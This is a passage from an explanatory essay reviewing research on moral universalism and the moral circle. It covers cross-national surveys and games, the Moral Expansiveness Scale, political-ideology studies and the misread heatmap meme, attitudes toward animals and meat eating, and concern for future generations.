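The $1,000 was hypothetical, so respondents could be generous to strangers at no cost to themselves. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021), in *Moral Universalism*, developed this measure of universalism and tested it in the United States, where hypothetical answers correlated strongly with choices about real money. Universalists there also gave less to local charities and more to national and international ones. No comparable test exists for the other 59 countries. The best substitute is a Gallup question about whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. People who split the money evenly were about 6 percentage points more likely to say yes than people who gave strangers nothing, and the difference was almost the same in richer and poorer countries.

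Respondents may also have found it hard to imagine that a foreigner had the same standard of living as a compatriot. A German who pictured a poor foreigner might give more, and an Ethiopian who pictured a rich one might give less. The survey would then overstate universalism in rich countries and understate it in poor ones.

More troubling, the stranger received more than the insider in 11 percent of the answers. Cappelen and colleagues found signs that many of these answers were backward, though some people may truly prefer strangers. Among people who gave strangers up to half the money, those who gave more were also more likely to have helped a stranger, but the relationship reversed among people who gave more than half. That makes sense if respondents or interviewers had confused the two recipients, so that a recorded gift of $900 to a stranger was really a gift of $900 to the insider.

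The researchers reversed the answers of people who had never favored the insider and had favored the stranger in at least half of their decisions. This changed the scores of 4,328 people, or 6.8 percent of the sample. The most common pattern among them was to give everything to the more distant recipient every time. The correction is one-sided because it doesn't change the answers of anyone who favored insiders by mistake. Dropping the suspect respondents, along with an equal number who had given the mirror-image answers, produced almost identical results.

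The overall favoritism would remain without the correction. Even if every one of the 6.8 percent had moved from one extreme to the other, the average share for the more distant person would rise only from about 37 to about 44 percent. But the correction greatly changes some countries' rankings. It moves India from the most universalist of the 60 countries to third from the bottom, and Uganda and Vietnam from the top 15 to the bottom 10. With or without it, China and Israel have the lowest scores and no rich Western country reaches the top 16. The main conclusions therefore hold, but the exact ranking of countries is much less certain.

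### Why the 42-nation game found smaller differences

Nationality explained only about 1 percent of the variance in favoritism in the 42-nation game, compared with 8.4 percent in the survey. Measured in standard deviations and relative to the differences between individuals, the differences between countries were nearly three times as large in the survey as in the game.

The survey's wider range of insiders can't be the explanation. For that, countries would have to differ more in their devotion to family than in their attachment to the nation, but the country averages varied slightly more on the question about compatriots and foreigners than on the questions about domestic strangers.

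A better explanation is that survey respondents chose between two other people, while players in the game chose between themselves and one partner at a time. Romano and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason their results conflict with earlier research. Suppose two people each give a foreigner 0.58 of the weight they give a compatriot. Anna gives a compatriot half the weight she gives herself, and Ben gives a compatriot only a tenth of his own. In the survey, both would give the compatriot $634 and the foreigner $366. Now suppose each has 10 units to share with a partner who has nothing, which is simpler than the real game. By the same logarithmic formula, Anna gives a compatriot 3.3 units and a foreigner 2.2, while Ben gives them 0.9 and 0.5. Ben's selfishness reduces the gap to 0.4 units in the game, compared with Anna's 1.1, but it doesn't affect how he divides the money in the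 survey.

Players in the game also had to guess what their partner would do. They expected more from compatriots, and players with a stronger expectation of this showed more favoritism. If people in most nations share that expectation, it would add a similar amount of favoritism nearly everywhere and make nations look more alike. In the survey, by contrast, neither recipient could return the favor.

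The samples probably also contributed. Online panels attract people with internet access, who may resemble one another across borders more than whole populations do. The game included only three countries in sub-Saharan Africa, a region that had many of the survey's highest scores.

The rankings of the 33 nations in both studies agree only loosely. The rank correlation between universalism in the survey and a lack of favoritism in the game is about 0.25, which is weak enough to be chance. If the game were simply a less sensitive version of the survey, the rankings should be more similar. The Chinese showed strong favoritism in both studies, and Nigerians and Peruvians showed little in either. But Venezuelans, who favored compatriots most in the game, were more universalist than average in the survey, and the Japanese were the other way around. The survey better shows how people weigh outsiders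 against insiders, because respondents had nothing to gain or lose. The game better shows how people treat outsiders when kindness requires a sacrifice and they hope for something in return.

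## Ratings of moral concern by country and political ideology

The $1,000 question shows how people weigh outsiders against insiders, but not how much they care about either, and it leaves out animals, rivers and forests. Psychologists have tried to fill both gaps by asking people to rate their concern for a long list of beings and things. These ratings cover more of the moral circle than any game does, but a high rating requires no sacrifice, so people can claim more concern than they would act on.

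### Thirty entities and four zones

Most of this research uses the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues introduced in *Moral Expansiveness* (2016). People place 30 entities in four zones. Entities in the inner circle get 3 points. They deserve the highest concern, and the person feels personally responsible for their treatment. Entities in the outer circle get 2 points and deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. Entities on the fringes get 1 point and deserve minimal concern, with no duty to look after them. Entities outside the boundary get 0, and the instructions describe concern for them as "extreme or nonsensical."

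The entities fall into ten categories of three. The outgroup category, for instance, consists of a foreign citizen, a member of the opposing political party and somebody with different religious beliefs. Other entities include a co-worker, a refugee, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a bee, a rose bush and a coral reef. Category scores range from 0 to 9, and total scores from 0 to 90.

In the first study, 117 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, had an average total of 44.2, with individual totals ranging from 17 to 84. Nearly everyone gave family and friends the maximum rating. The participants' own group came next, followed by other kinds of people, then animals and nature, and finally murderers, terrorists and child molesters.

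Unlike the $1,000 question, the scale has an option for no concern, so it can help distinguish people who care less about outsiders from people who don't care about them. The outgroup averaged 4.5 out of 9, or 1.5 per entity, halfway between minimal and moderate concern. The average and spread of the answers imply that at most about 15 percent of participants gave all three outgroup entities no concern, and the true figure is probably much lower. But this is a small online sample, and some people may be embarrassed to tell a researcher that foreigners deserve no concern.

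Average scores also vary between samples. In the second study, 119 Americans from the same site averaged 54.1, ten points more than the first group. Comparisons between people who took the survey under the same conditions are therefore more reliable than claims about how much moral concern a population has.

### How one total can hide opposite circles

Imagine two respondents, Carla and David, who both score 46. The table shows their answers beside the averages from Crimston and colleagues' first study.

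| Category (0 to 9 points each) | Carla | David | US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 9 | 9 | 8.9 |
| Own group | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Revered people, such as soldiers | 7 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Stigmatized people, such as refugees | 8 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Outgroup | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Villains | 3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 2 | 8 | 3.9 |
| Chicken, fish, bee | 0 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Plants | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
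| Reefs, forests and parks | 1 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Total | 46 | 46 | 44.2 |

Carla gives 43 of the 46 points to people, while David gives 28 to nature. Their totals make them look equally expansive, even though Carla cares much more than David about foreigners and much less about dolphins.

In Crimston and colleagues' first study, concern for the outgroup and concern for the environment were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.15, which could be due to chance), so someone's rating of a forest was a poor guide to their rating of a foreigner. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021), in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, also warned that total scores can conceal such differences. They linked valuing nature over outgroups to anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities in nonhuman things) and to dehumanization of people.

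In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 7,443 students and about 640,000 participants in large national surveys around the world. At least 25 percent of people valued nature over humans, and about 35 percent valued humans over nature. Putting nature first was more common in countries with higher human development and better environmental performance, although national characteristics explained only 5 to 7 percent of the variance.

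People who put nature first were somewhat more biased against outgroups, but Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people value humans less when they value nature more. These results are compatible because someone can rank forests above foreigners either by caring unusually little about foreigners, as David does, or by caring an ordinary amount about foreigners and even more about forests.

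### Students in 36 countries and adults in 69

*Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) is probably the largest published comparison of total scores between countries. It covers 6,665 university students in 36 countries. The students' scores averaged 45.9, with a standard deviation of 13.2, and country explained only about 4 percent of the variance. If we pick two countries at random and one student from each, the student from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score about 56 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for universalism in the 60-country survey was about 60 percent.

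The 4 percent may be too low for whole populations, since students tend to be young and educated in every country, and the sample leaned toward richer countries. But some of the 4 percent may only reflect national habits in answering questionnaires, such as a reluctance to choose extreme answers.

Kirkland and colleagues expected people to have wider moral circles where social ties were stronger. Students rated how much they agreed with the statement "I completely trust most other people." Those who were more trusting than others in their country scored higher, but only by about 0.9 points for each standard deviation of trust. Countries with more trusting students did not have reliably higher scores. The study doesn't show whether trust leads people to care about strangers or caring about strangers leads people to trust them.

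Students who saw a large gap between rich and poor in their country also scored slightly lower than their compatriots. Official inequality figures were unrelated to scores, as were national wealth, the murder rate and democracy. The democracy result does not support the tentative evidence from the 60-country survey that living under democracy makes people more universalist. It is only weak evidence against it, however, because the total score includes concern for bees and rose bushes and is therefore a poor measure of how people regard other people.

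The preprint *Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries* tested whether attachment to a group narrows people's moral concern. Among 51,404 adults, moral circles were wider in people with a stronger sense of social belonging and narrower in those high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. How strongly people identified with their nation was unrelated to the breadth of their moral circles. These findings are more evidence against Sumner's claim that loyalty and hatred grow together.

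The same people also decided how to divide a fixed amount between themselves, a national charity and an international charity. Those with wider circles kept less and gave more to both charities. This is a better test than another questionnaire would be, because money put toward one option was not available for the others. Women, older people, people who thought they had higher social status and people on the political left reported wider circles.

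### Seven studies of liberals and conservatives

Claims about politics and the moral circle have attracted far more public attention than these comparisons between countries. Many of them go back to *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), which argued that liberals are more universalist, meaning that they direct more concern toward distant and loosely connected groups, and that conservatives are more parochial. The paper uses "liberal" for the left generally. The table shows how strongly conservatism correlated with the main measure or measures in each of the paper's seven studies.

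| Study | People | Measure | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 3,364 | Love of family | 0.065 |
| | | Love of friends | −0.065 |
| | | Love of all others | −0.20 |
| 1b | 13,156 | Valuing national security | 0.46 |
| | | Valuing peace and equality for all | −0.41 |
| 1c | 14,178 | Identifying with country | 0.28 |
| | | Identifying with all humanity | −0.34 |
| 2a | 4,428 | Preferring dots that move loosely | −0.20 |
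| 2b | 2,074 | Preferring dots that move loosely | −0.15 |
| 3a | 131 | Share of 100 "moral units" given to humans | 0.32 |
| 3b | 263 | Share of unlimited moral units given to humans | 0.14 |

Conservatives and liberals differed most in what they said about the nation and the world, and hardly at all in their love for their families. The correlation between ideology and love of family was 0.065, so ideology accounted for less than half a percent of the variation. Waytz and colleagues call correlations of this size exceedingly small.

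In the studies with dots, people watched pairs of short animations and chose the one they liked better. Some groups of dots stayed in a fixed shape, and others moved more freely. Waytz and colleagues tested whether the political difference would remain when the images had nothing to do with politics, and found that it did. They suggest that a general preference for order or openness leads people toward tighter or looser social circles. However, liking orderly dots is very different from being indifferent to foreigners, and the researchers had designed both experiments to test another idea and reinterpreted them later.

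The last two studies included nonhuman categories. Participants divided 100 moral units, described as a kind of currency for helping and showing empathy, among 16 categories, nine of them human, ranging from immediate family to "all things in existence." Conservatives gave a larger share to humans than liberals did, and people of all political views mostly thought their own division was ideal. When other participants could hand out as many units as they liked, conservatives still gave humans a larger share, but the link with ideology was weaker.

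Waytz and colleagues also report that liberals and conservatives gave out similar total amounts in the unlimited version, and conclude that the two groups differ in how they distribute moral concern but not in how much they have. That conclusion is shaky because individual totals ranged from 10 units to 10⁵³, so a few enormous answers can outweigh all the others.

The five larger studies sampled visitors to a research website, where liberals greatly outnumbered conservatives. Waytz and colleagues found the same general pattern in nationally representative American data from the World Values Survey. The pattern also held in Canada, Australia and Western Europe but was less consistent in Eastern Europe.

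### What the heatmap plots

In a task separate from dividing units, participants in Study 3a saw the 16 categories as rings, with immediate family in the center and all things in existence at the edge. Each ring included everything inside it. Participants clicked on the ring that best showed how far their moral circle extended, and the researchers made one heatmap of liberals' clicks and another of conservatives' clicks.

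According to Know Your Meme's *Moral Circles Heatmap*, the conservatives' map is brightest around "all of your friends" and the liberals' map around all living things in the universe. In 2024, conservatives began using the pictures in online arguments as proof that liberals care less about their families than about strangers, or even plants. Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that the US Department of Homeland Security has used the heatmap to make a similar claim.

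The center of the liberals' heatmap is dark because few liberals said that their concern stopped at their family. This does not mean that they don't care about their family. Similarly, if people marked the farthest place they had ever traveled to, few would mark their hometown, even though they had all been there. Big Think likewise points out that the heatmaps do not show that either side cares more about any category.

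The paper made the mistake easier to make. According to its text and method description, the heatmaps come from clicks on the edge of the circle, but the caption calls them maps of "highest moral allocation" and gives their values in units, the word used in the other task. The maps also have different scales, with a peak of 20 for liberals and 12 for conservatives, so equally bright spots represent different values.

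Even the correct reading, taken literally, implies that a conservative who clicked on "all of your friends" was unconcerned about wrongs done to an acquaintance, let alone a compatriot, which few people believe. Some participants may have clicked where most of their concern lay, despite the instructions. The study included only 64 liberals and 36 conservatives, so the heatmaps are weak evidence about anyone's moral circle.

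The 100-unit task doesn't support the political claim either, even though liberals did give a larger share to nonhumans. Suppose someone with five close relatives gives 5 units to immediate family and 20 to the people of all continents. Each relative gets one unit, while each of the roughly 8 billion other people gets about 2.5 billionths of a unit. Participants may not have been thinking about individuals at all, but giving a large share to a huge category is compatible with caring hundreds of millions of times more about a sister than about a stranger.

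### Testing whether liberals put strangers first

In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), Kyle Fiore Law, who also led the study of nature and outgroups, tested the claim with Seoyeon Bae, Stylianos Syropoulos and Liane Young, one of Waytz's original co-authors. Law told Dolan that the earlier tasks were based on the assumption that concern spreads outward step by step, so they were badly suited to detecting whether people care less about those close to them when they care more about those far away. The Moral Expansiveness Scale doesn't depend on this assumption because people rate each entity separately.

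The first analysis used a short version of the scale with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and the second combined four online samples totaling 3,201 people. For the third, the researchers recruited 899 people, with similar numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and registered their plans in advance. These participants first rated each entity freely and then divided 100 points of moral concern among categories such as close others, human outgroups, future generations, animals, plants and criminals.

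In all three analyses, every ideological group gave the most concern to the people closest to them. In the free ratings, liberals gave more concern than conservatives did to outgroups and nature, and no less to family and friends. When they had only 100 points to divide, liberals gave more to plants and future generations and slightly less to the people closest to them.

Contrary to the meme, very conservative people in the representative sample showed no clear gap between their concern for insiders and for outsiders, because they reported somewhat less concern for relatives than other groups did. This pattern did not appear in the third analysis, and Law treats it as a lead for further research rather than a firm finding.

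Ideology often explained only about 1 to 3 percent of the variance in concern for distant groups. Of two Americans picked at random, the more liberal one would report more concern for a given distant group only about 53 to 56 percent of the time. The preference for family and friends was much larger than this ideological difference. An American's politics therefore only weakly predicts whether that person cares about outsiders and barely predicts whether they put family first.

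### When concern adds up and when it trades off

The free ratings suggest that caring more about strangers does not reduce concern for relatives. *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, found that people who gave distant others more concern also tended to give more to close others. In Crimston and colleagues' first study, participants' ratings of their own group and of the outgroup correlated at 0.64.

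Some of this agreement may come from how people fill in questionnaires. A person who tends to choose high numbers will choose them for both insiders and outsiders. Family and friends also score so close to the maximum that their ratings can't differ much from person to person. A parent who would give up everything for a child and one who would give up a good deal can both put the child in the inner circle. If liberals cared somewhat less than conservatives about their families but still put them in the inner circle, the free ratings would not show the difference.

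A fixed number of points has the opposite problem, because a point given to one category can't be given to another. If people distributed 100 points at random among seven categories, the average correlation between two categories would be −1/6, and some people would appear to favor plants over their families by chance. The negative correlations in the 100-point task therefore can't show that concern for outsiders reduces concern for insiders. The ranking of the categories is more informative, because the fixed total didn't require people to put family and friends first.

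Studies of giving suggest that broad moral concern can increase giving overall or reduce giving to those nearby. In the 69-country preprint, people with wide moral circles gave more to national and international charities, and the extra money came from what they would otherwise have kept. But Enke and colleagues found that American universalists gave less to local charities than other people did. The findings may differ because the studies measured moral concern differently. People score high on universalism if they put relatively little extra weight on those near them, while people can also score high on the Moral Expansiveness Scale by caring a lot about everybody.

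Whether people must trade concern for one group against concern for another also depends on what that concern requires. Money spent on a hospital abroad can't be spent on one at home, but refraining from robbing or bombing foreigners usually takes nothing from one's family, so people can extend that kind of concern to everyone at once.

### Ideology and behavior in 42 nations

If liberals have wider circles of moral concern, they should treat foreigners better even when it costs them something. *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, although most participants played for imaginary money. After playing, the 18,411 participants rated their political ideology from 0 (strongly conservative) to 10 (strongly liberal).

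| What liberals did, compared with conservatives | Correlation with liberalism | Nations where it was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more to partners of every kind | 0.03 | 4 of 42 |
| Favored compatriots less | −0.02 | 6 of 42 |
| Identified less with their nation | −0.07 | 19 of 42 |
| Identified more with the world as a whole | 0.11 | 21 of 42 |

All four differences were in the direction the researchers had predicted, but ideology explained about 0.04 percent of the variance in favoritism toward compatriots (a correlation of −0.02). Liberals were slightly more generous partly because they expected their partners to give more.

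The links between ideology and behavior were stronger in richer and better-governed nations. Similarly, in the 60-country survey, universalism predicted left-wing views mainly in the rich West. The link between politics and favoritism may therefore be weaker in other countries than American research suggests. However, the measure of ideology was crude, because one question had to cover very different political systems. The national samples were also large enough to detect favoritism but often too small to detect such slight effects of ideology, so these effects may also exist in the nations where they weren't statistically significant.

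Ideology was more closely related to what people said about themselves than to how they played the game. Liberalism correlated several times as strongly with identification with the world as with either result from the game. People on the left may partly be describing an ideal they want to live up to, or one their friends expect of them. Alternatively, behavior in the game may have been harder to measure. A player's favoritism is the difference between two small sets of decisions, each with some random variation, which would hide part of any real link with politics.

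### What costless ratings can show

Ratings are somewhat related to what people are willing to give up. In Crimston and colleagues' second study, people with higher totals said they would be more likely to donate a kidney to a stranger, or part of an inheritance to environmental causes. Like the ratings, these answers were hypothetical and required no sacrifice. In a later study, researchers asked people to spend time on a letter-writing campaign for the Nonhuman Rights Project. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of joining by about 6 percent, so a ten-point difference would raise them by about 80 percent. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the true effect could be close to zero. Because the campaign concerned nonhumans, the result is also weak evidence about willingness to help foreigners.

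The four zones can't be converted into altruism weights. Someone who puts a brother in the inner circle and a foreigner in the outer circle gives them 3 points and 2 points, but the foreigner doesn't necessarily count two-thirds as much. The foreigner's weight could be 0.5 or 0.001. The zones show the order in which people say they would place others, and the 2026 study suggests that this order is much the same for Americans of all political views. Kirkland and colleagues add that the nested-circle picture may lead people to judge each entity against the others, so even a rating without a fixed budget may be partly relative.

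A rating of zero is more believable than a rating of 1, because most people want to seem caring and have little reason to hide their concern. Someone who rates a foreigner 1 might not make even a tiny sacrifice to help, but a rating of zero is probably sincere. In Crimston and colleagues' first study, murderers, terrorists and child molesters averaged about 0.37 points each. Because the lowest rating above zero is 1, at least 63 percent of those ratings must have been zeros. For these Americans, then, what a person had done could matter more than nationality, religion or party. A ruler who shared their values might give ordinary foreigners some weight and still give none to opponents he regarded as terrorists.

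## Concern for animals, future people and artificial minds

If civilization lasts, most of the beings that powerful people's decisions affect may be farm animals, people born centuries from now, or AI systems, if such systems can have experiences. None of them can vote, rebel or repay a kindness, so what happens to them depends mainly on how much people care about them for their own sake, and on whether people act on that concern.

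### Weighing animals against humans

*The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) introduced a questionnaire that measures speciesism by asking how far people agree with six statements, such as that animals always count for less than humans or that humans may use animals however they want. In five studies of students and online samples, scores differed widely between people, and each person's score was stable. People with higher scores tended to be more prejudiced against other groups of humans and were less willing to give money or time to help animals. The scores also helped predict what people chose to eat.

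Caviola and colleagues found that species affected how much people valued animals, even after accounting for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. Caviola's central hypothesis in *How we value animals* (2019), a thesis covering 18 studies and 8,218 participants, was that species membership is the main reason people value animals less than humans. *Humans first* (2022), by Caviola, Stefan Schubert and others, tested this more directly by describing animals whose mental capacities equaled or exceeded those of the humans in the same scenario. Most participants still put the humans first. They also gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, so beliefs about animal minds are part of the explanation too.

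Many participants in *Humans first* thought that every species should put its own members first. This view resembles the argument for special duties to family and country, and it explains why some people who reject racism see nothing wrong with speciesism. Hopster (2019) notes in *The Speciesism Debate* that ethicists disagree about whether speciesism is a prejudice.

Reasoning may reduce concern for animals, although Singer expected it to widen the moral circle. In *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) asked some participants to rely on emotion and others to deliberate. Those who deliberated favored humans over animals more strongly but favored dogs over other animals less. People seem to feel warmly toward animals, especially dogs, and then conclude on reflection that humans have a higher status. Singer could still be right about the long run, because a few minutes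 of deliberation in an experiment is very different from years of moral argument.

In a 2021 study by Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues, almost all adults said they would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs, although children were much more willing to save the animals. Most of the adults were probably following a rule that human lives come first. Someone with that rule might sacrifice any number of animals to save a human and still care about animals when no human life is at stake. If some adults were instead adding up years of life, and assumed that the human would lose 40 years and each dog 8, they were choosing 40 human years over 800 dog years. That would imply that they valued a year of a dog's life at less than a twentieth of a year of a human's.

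### What people say about farm animals, and what they eat

Most decisions about farm animals don't put human lives at stake, and most people say that animals' welfare matters. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 91 percent of 825 American adults surveyed agreed that society should protect the welfare of animals for their own sake. In a 2023 poll for the European Commission, 84 percent of EU citizens wanted their country to protect farm animals better.

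This concern extends beyond the rich West. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, asked people in five countries to divide 100 points of moral concern. Participants in Argentina, the Philippines and South Africa generally gave more to animals and plants than those in Australia and the United Kingdom did. But the survey was online and in English, so it probably missed most of the rural poor, and it did not ask specifically about farm animals.

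People nonetheless slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is nearly 11 animals per person. The number rose by about 1.85 percent in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. World meat production reached 374 million tonnes, 7 million more than in 2023, according to the FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025).

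Most of the more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for meat each year are chickens. Ducks come second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so a shopper who replaces beef with chicken causes many more deaths. The total excludes animals such as the male chicks that egg producers kill at birth, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. There is no official count of fish because the FAO measures them by weight, but fishing fleets probably catch more than a trillion a year.

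High slaughter rates occur in different regions and cultures. Faunalytics reports that China kills the most land animals, nearly twice as many as the second-ranked United States, but is not among the top ten countries per person. Belarus and Guyana kill by far the most per person. These figures count animals in the country where they are slaughtered, so they partly reflect exports and are an imperfect guide to what each country's people eat.

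Most farm animals don't live in conditions that many people would call good. Green Queen, a food news site, cites an estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any one time, live on factory farms. Someone who eats meat might think that killing an animal is acceptable if it has had a good life, but many people would say that most farm animals don't meet that condition.

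Most people who express concern for animals also eat meat. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes a nationally representative American sample in which 90 percent ate meat and 3 percent were vegetarian or vegan. If this sample resembles the one in which 91 percent wanted society to protect animals, at least 81 percent of Americans both want this protection and eat meat.

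### The meat paradox

People dislike hurting animals but like eating them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. People can resolve it by giving up meat, but it is easier to believe that the animals they eat don't matter much or can't suffer much.

Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian tested whether eating meat can produce such beliefs. In their 2010 experiment, participants ate either dried beef or cashew nuts, supposedly for a study of consumer behavior. They then chose from a list the animals they felt obliged to show moral concern for. Those who had eaten beef chose fewer animals and rated a cow as less deserving of moral concern. The snacks were randomly assigned, so prior differences between meat lovers and other people are an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment was small and did not test whether the change lasted beyond a few minutes.

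Later experiments by the same group suggest that people also see animals as having less of a mind when they think about eating them. Participants generally attributed less mental life to animals they considered edible. Meat eaters attributed less to a cow or a sheep after reading that it would become food than after reading that it would spend its life in a field.

Other people keep a high opinion of animals but avoid thinking about where meat comes from. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, about three-quarters of US adults said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. Factory farms produce nearly all of the country's chicken, so many of these people must have been mistaken. Some may never have learned how farms work, and others may have preferred not to find out. Meat eaters also defend eating meat as natural, normal, necessary or enjoyable.

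Motivated belief can't explain every case, because a person might care about chickens and correctly think that buying one fewer will make almost no difference to how farms operate. Food economists describe a gap between voting and buying, in which many people buy cheap eggs but vote to ban cages, perhaps because a ban changes every farm at once and makes their neighbors pay too. Votes are therefore a better test of concern for animals than purchases, as long as voters realize that a ban will raise prices.

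| Vote | Proposal | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban sales of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Set minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and calves, including for imports | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming over 25 years, including for imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large factory farms in the county | 15% |

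Voters in Massachusetts and California supported giving animals more room, and voters in Denver and Sonoma rejected closing farms and slaughterhouses. The two sets of votes differ in other ways, since the local bans threatened the jobs of voters' neighbors. Even so, the results fit a small altruism weight for animals better than none. Most voters would have had no reason to accept higher prices in Massachusetts or California if they cared nothing for animals, unless they were thinking of food safety. A majority that gave animals nearly as much weight as humans would probably have supported more than larger pens.

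### Lives now and lives in a hundred years

A shopper who doubts that one purchase matters has even more reason to doubt that anything they do will help people centuries from now. Suppose Elena cares as much about a future person as about a living one, but thinks a sacrifice today has only a 1 percent chance of helping. She will act like Frank, who is certain his sacrifice would help but cares only 1 percent as much about the future person as about a living one. If both learned of a reliable way to help, Elena would make large sacrifices and Frank would make only small ones.

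In 1994, the economist Maureen Cropper and colleagues published a survey in which American households chose between programs that would save different numbers of lives, either immediately or later. The typical respondent treated one life saved now as equal to about 2.3 lives saved in 5 years, or about 45 lives saved in 100 years. If these answers reflect only how much respondents care about people living at different times, they give someone living a century from now about 2% of the weight of someone alive today.

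Concern also fell much faster at first than later. If it had kept falling at the rate of the first five years, one life now would have counted as much as about 17 million lives a century from now. People seem to distinguish sharply between now and later, but less between one distant date and another.

But many respondents who preferred to save lives now said that people in the future would have better technology and find other ways to save themselves. That is a reason to expect less from the program, and someone who cares equally about everyone could give it. The psychologist Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most called them equally bad. So 0.02 is probably much too low as a measure of concern.

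When asked directly, people still report less concern for generations further in the future. Law and colleagues used a questionnaire in which respondents rate their agreement with the same seven statements about people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now, assuming that humanity survives that long. In earlier research with this questionnaire, people typically agreed less strongly for more distant dates. Only an estimated 3 to 20 percent of Americans showed equal concern for all future generations. Many people place distant generations at the edge of the moral circle or outside it.

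### Leaving something for the next group

Experimenters can study how people treat future people by making later participants depend on earlier ones. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues gave groups of five a shared pool of 100 units worth real money, from which each player could take up to 20. If a group took no more than half the pool, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, the next group got nothing. Players would never meet the later groups, which could not reward or punish them.

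Most players took no more than their sustainable share of 10 units, but the pool nearly always ran out because one or two greedy members were enough to empty it. When players voted on how much to take and everyone received the median proposal, the pool nearly always survived. The majority was equally concerned for later groups in both versions, but this protected those groups only when the rules stopped a minority from overriding the majority. The stakes were low, however, and leaving enough for the next group meant giving up at most 10 units.

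Similar experiments outside the West have given mixed results. Shibly Shahrier, Koji Kotani and Tatsuyoshi Saijo ran one in Bangladesh in which each group chose how much to leave for the groups after it. Rural groups chose the sustainable option more often than urban groups, apparently because a larger share of rural people were generous in a separate task. People within one country can differ greatly, as in the prisoner's dilemma across 42 nations.

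### Appeals on behalf of future people

Law and colleagues tested whether short exercises could raise concern for future people. In the first exercise, participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child approach. The researchers asked whether it made a difference if the child cut herself in a week, a decade or a century, and answered that harm is harm whenever it occurs. Participants then read that future lives have as much value as present ones, and wrote about what they could do to help. In the second exercise, they imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech.

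In the first study, 1,582 Americans placed people living 100 to 100,000 years from now in the zones of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Both exercises moved future people closer to the center, with a *d* of about 0.25. The committee exercise also slightly raised concern for present-day outgroups, so participants did not seem to be shifting concern from those groups to future people.

In a second study, 1,588 Americans divided 100 points among 12 kinds of beings and things. The table groups these kinds and shows the average number of points each group received. The last row combines future generations with non-living things such as rocks, and shows what remained of the 100 points after the other rows.

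| Entries | No exercise | Broken glass | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances (4 entries) | 65.9 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Strangers and people in need (2) | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Mammals, other animals and plants (3) | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Future generations (2) and non-living things (1) | 8.8 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

Without an exercise, participants gave each of the two entries for future generations at most 4.4 points on average, compared with 5.4 for each entry for strangers and 16.5 for each entry for insiders. Future people therefore seem to receive less concern mostly because they are strangers, and to a smaller extent because they live later. After the exercises, participants gave future generations more points, taking them mainly from insiders.

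A third study tested the broken-glass exercise on about 5,600 people in the same five countries. Participants who had not done the exercise gave future generations about 10 of the 100 points. The exercise added one point (*d* = 0.11), and the increase was statistically significant in three of the five countries. Before any appeal, people in the three poorer countries tended to give future generations more points than Australians and Britons did. Law and colleagues suggest that less individualistic cultures may teach people to feel obligations to a wider community, but these samples of English speakers with internet access are a weak basis for comparing cultures.

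Some of these effects may be smaller than they look. Participants had just read that caring about the future was their moral responsibility, so some may have given the answer the researchers obviously wanted. In the two American studies, only 26 to 28 percent of participants were in the committee group, when random assignment should have put about a third there. More people probably gave up when asked to write a speech, and those who finished may have cared more about the future to begin with. However, Law and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar exercises increased donations to causes that benefit future people. Nobody measured how long the changes in these three studies lasted.

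The studies also can't show whether the appeals made participants care more about future people or feel more confident that they could help them. Both exercises combined the claim that future lives have equal value with the claim that the present generation can improve them. The questionnaire on future generations also combines concern and confidence in one score. A cleaner experiment would give some participants only the moral argument and others only evidence that they can help. The difference matters for predicting what someone with lasting power would do, because they would have less reason to doubt their influence on the future but might still not care about future people.

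### Whether AI systems can be harmed

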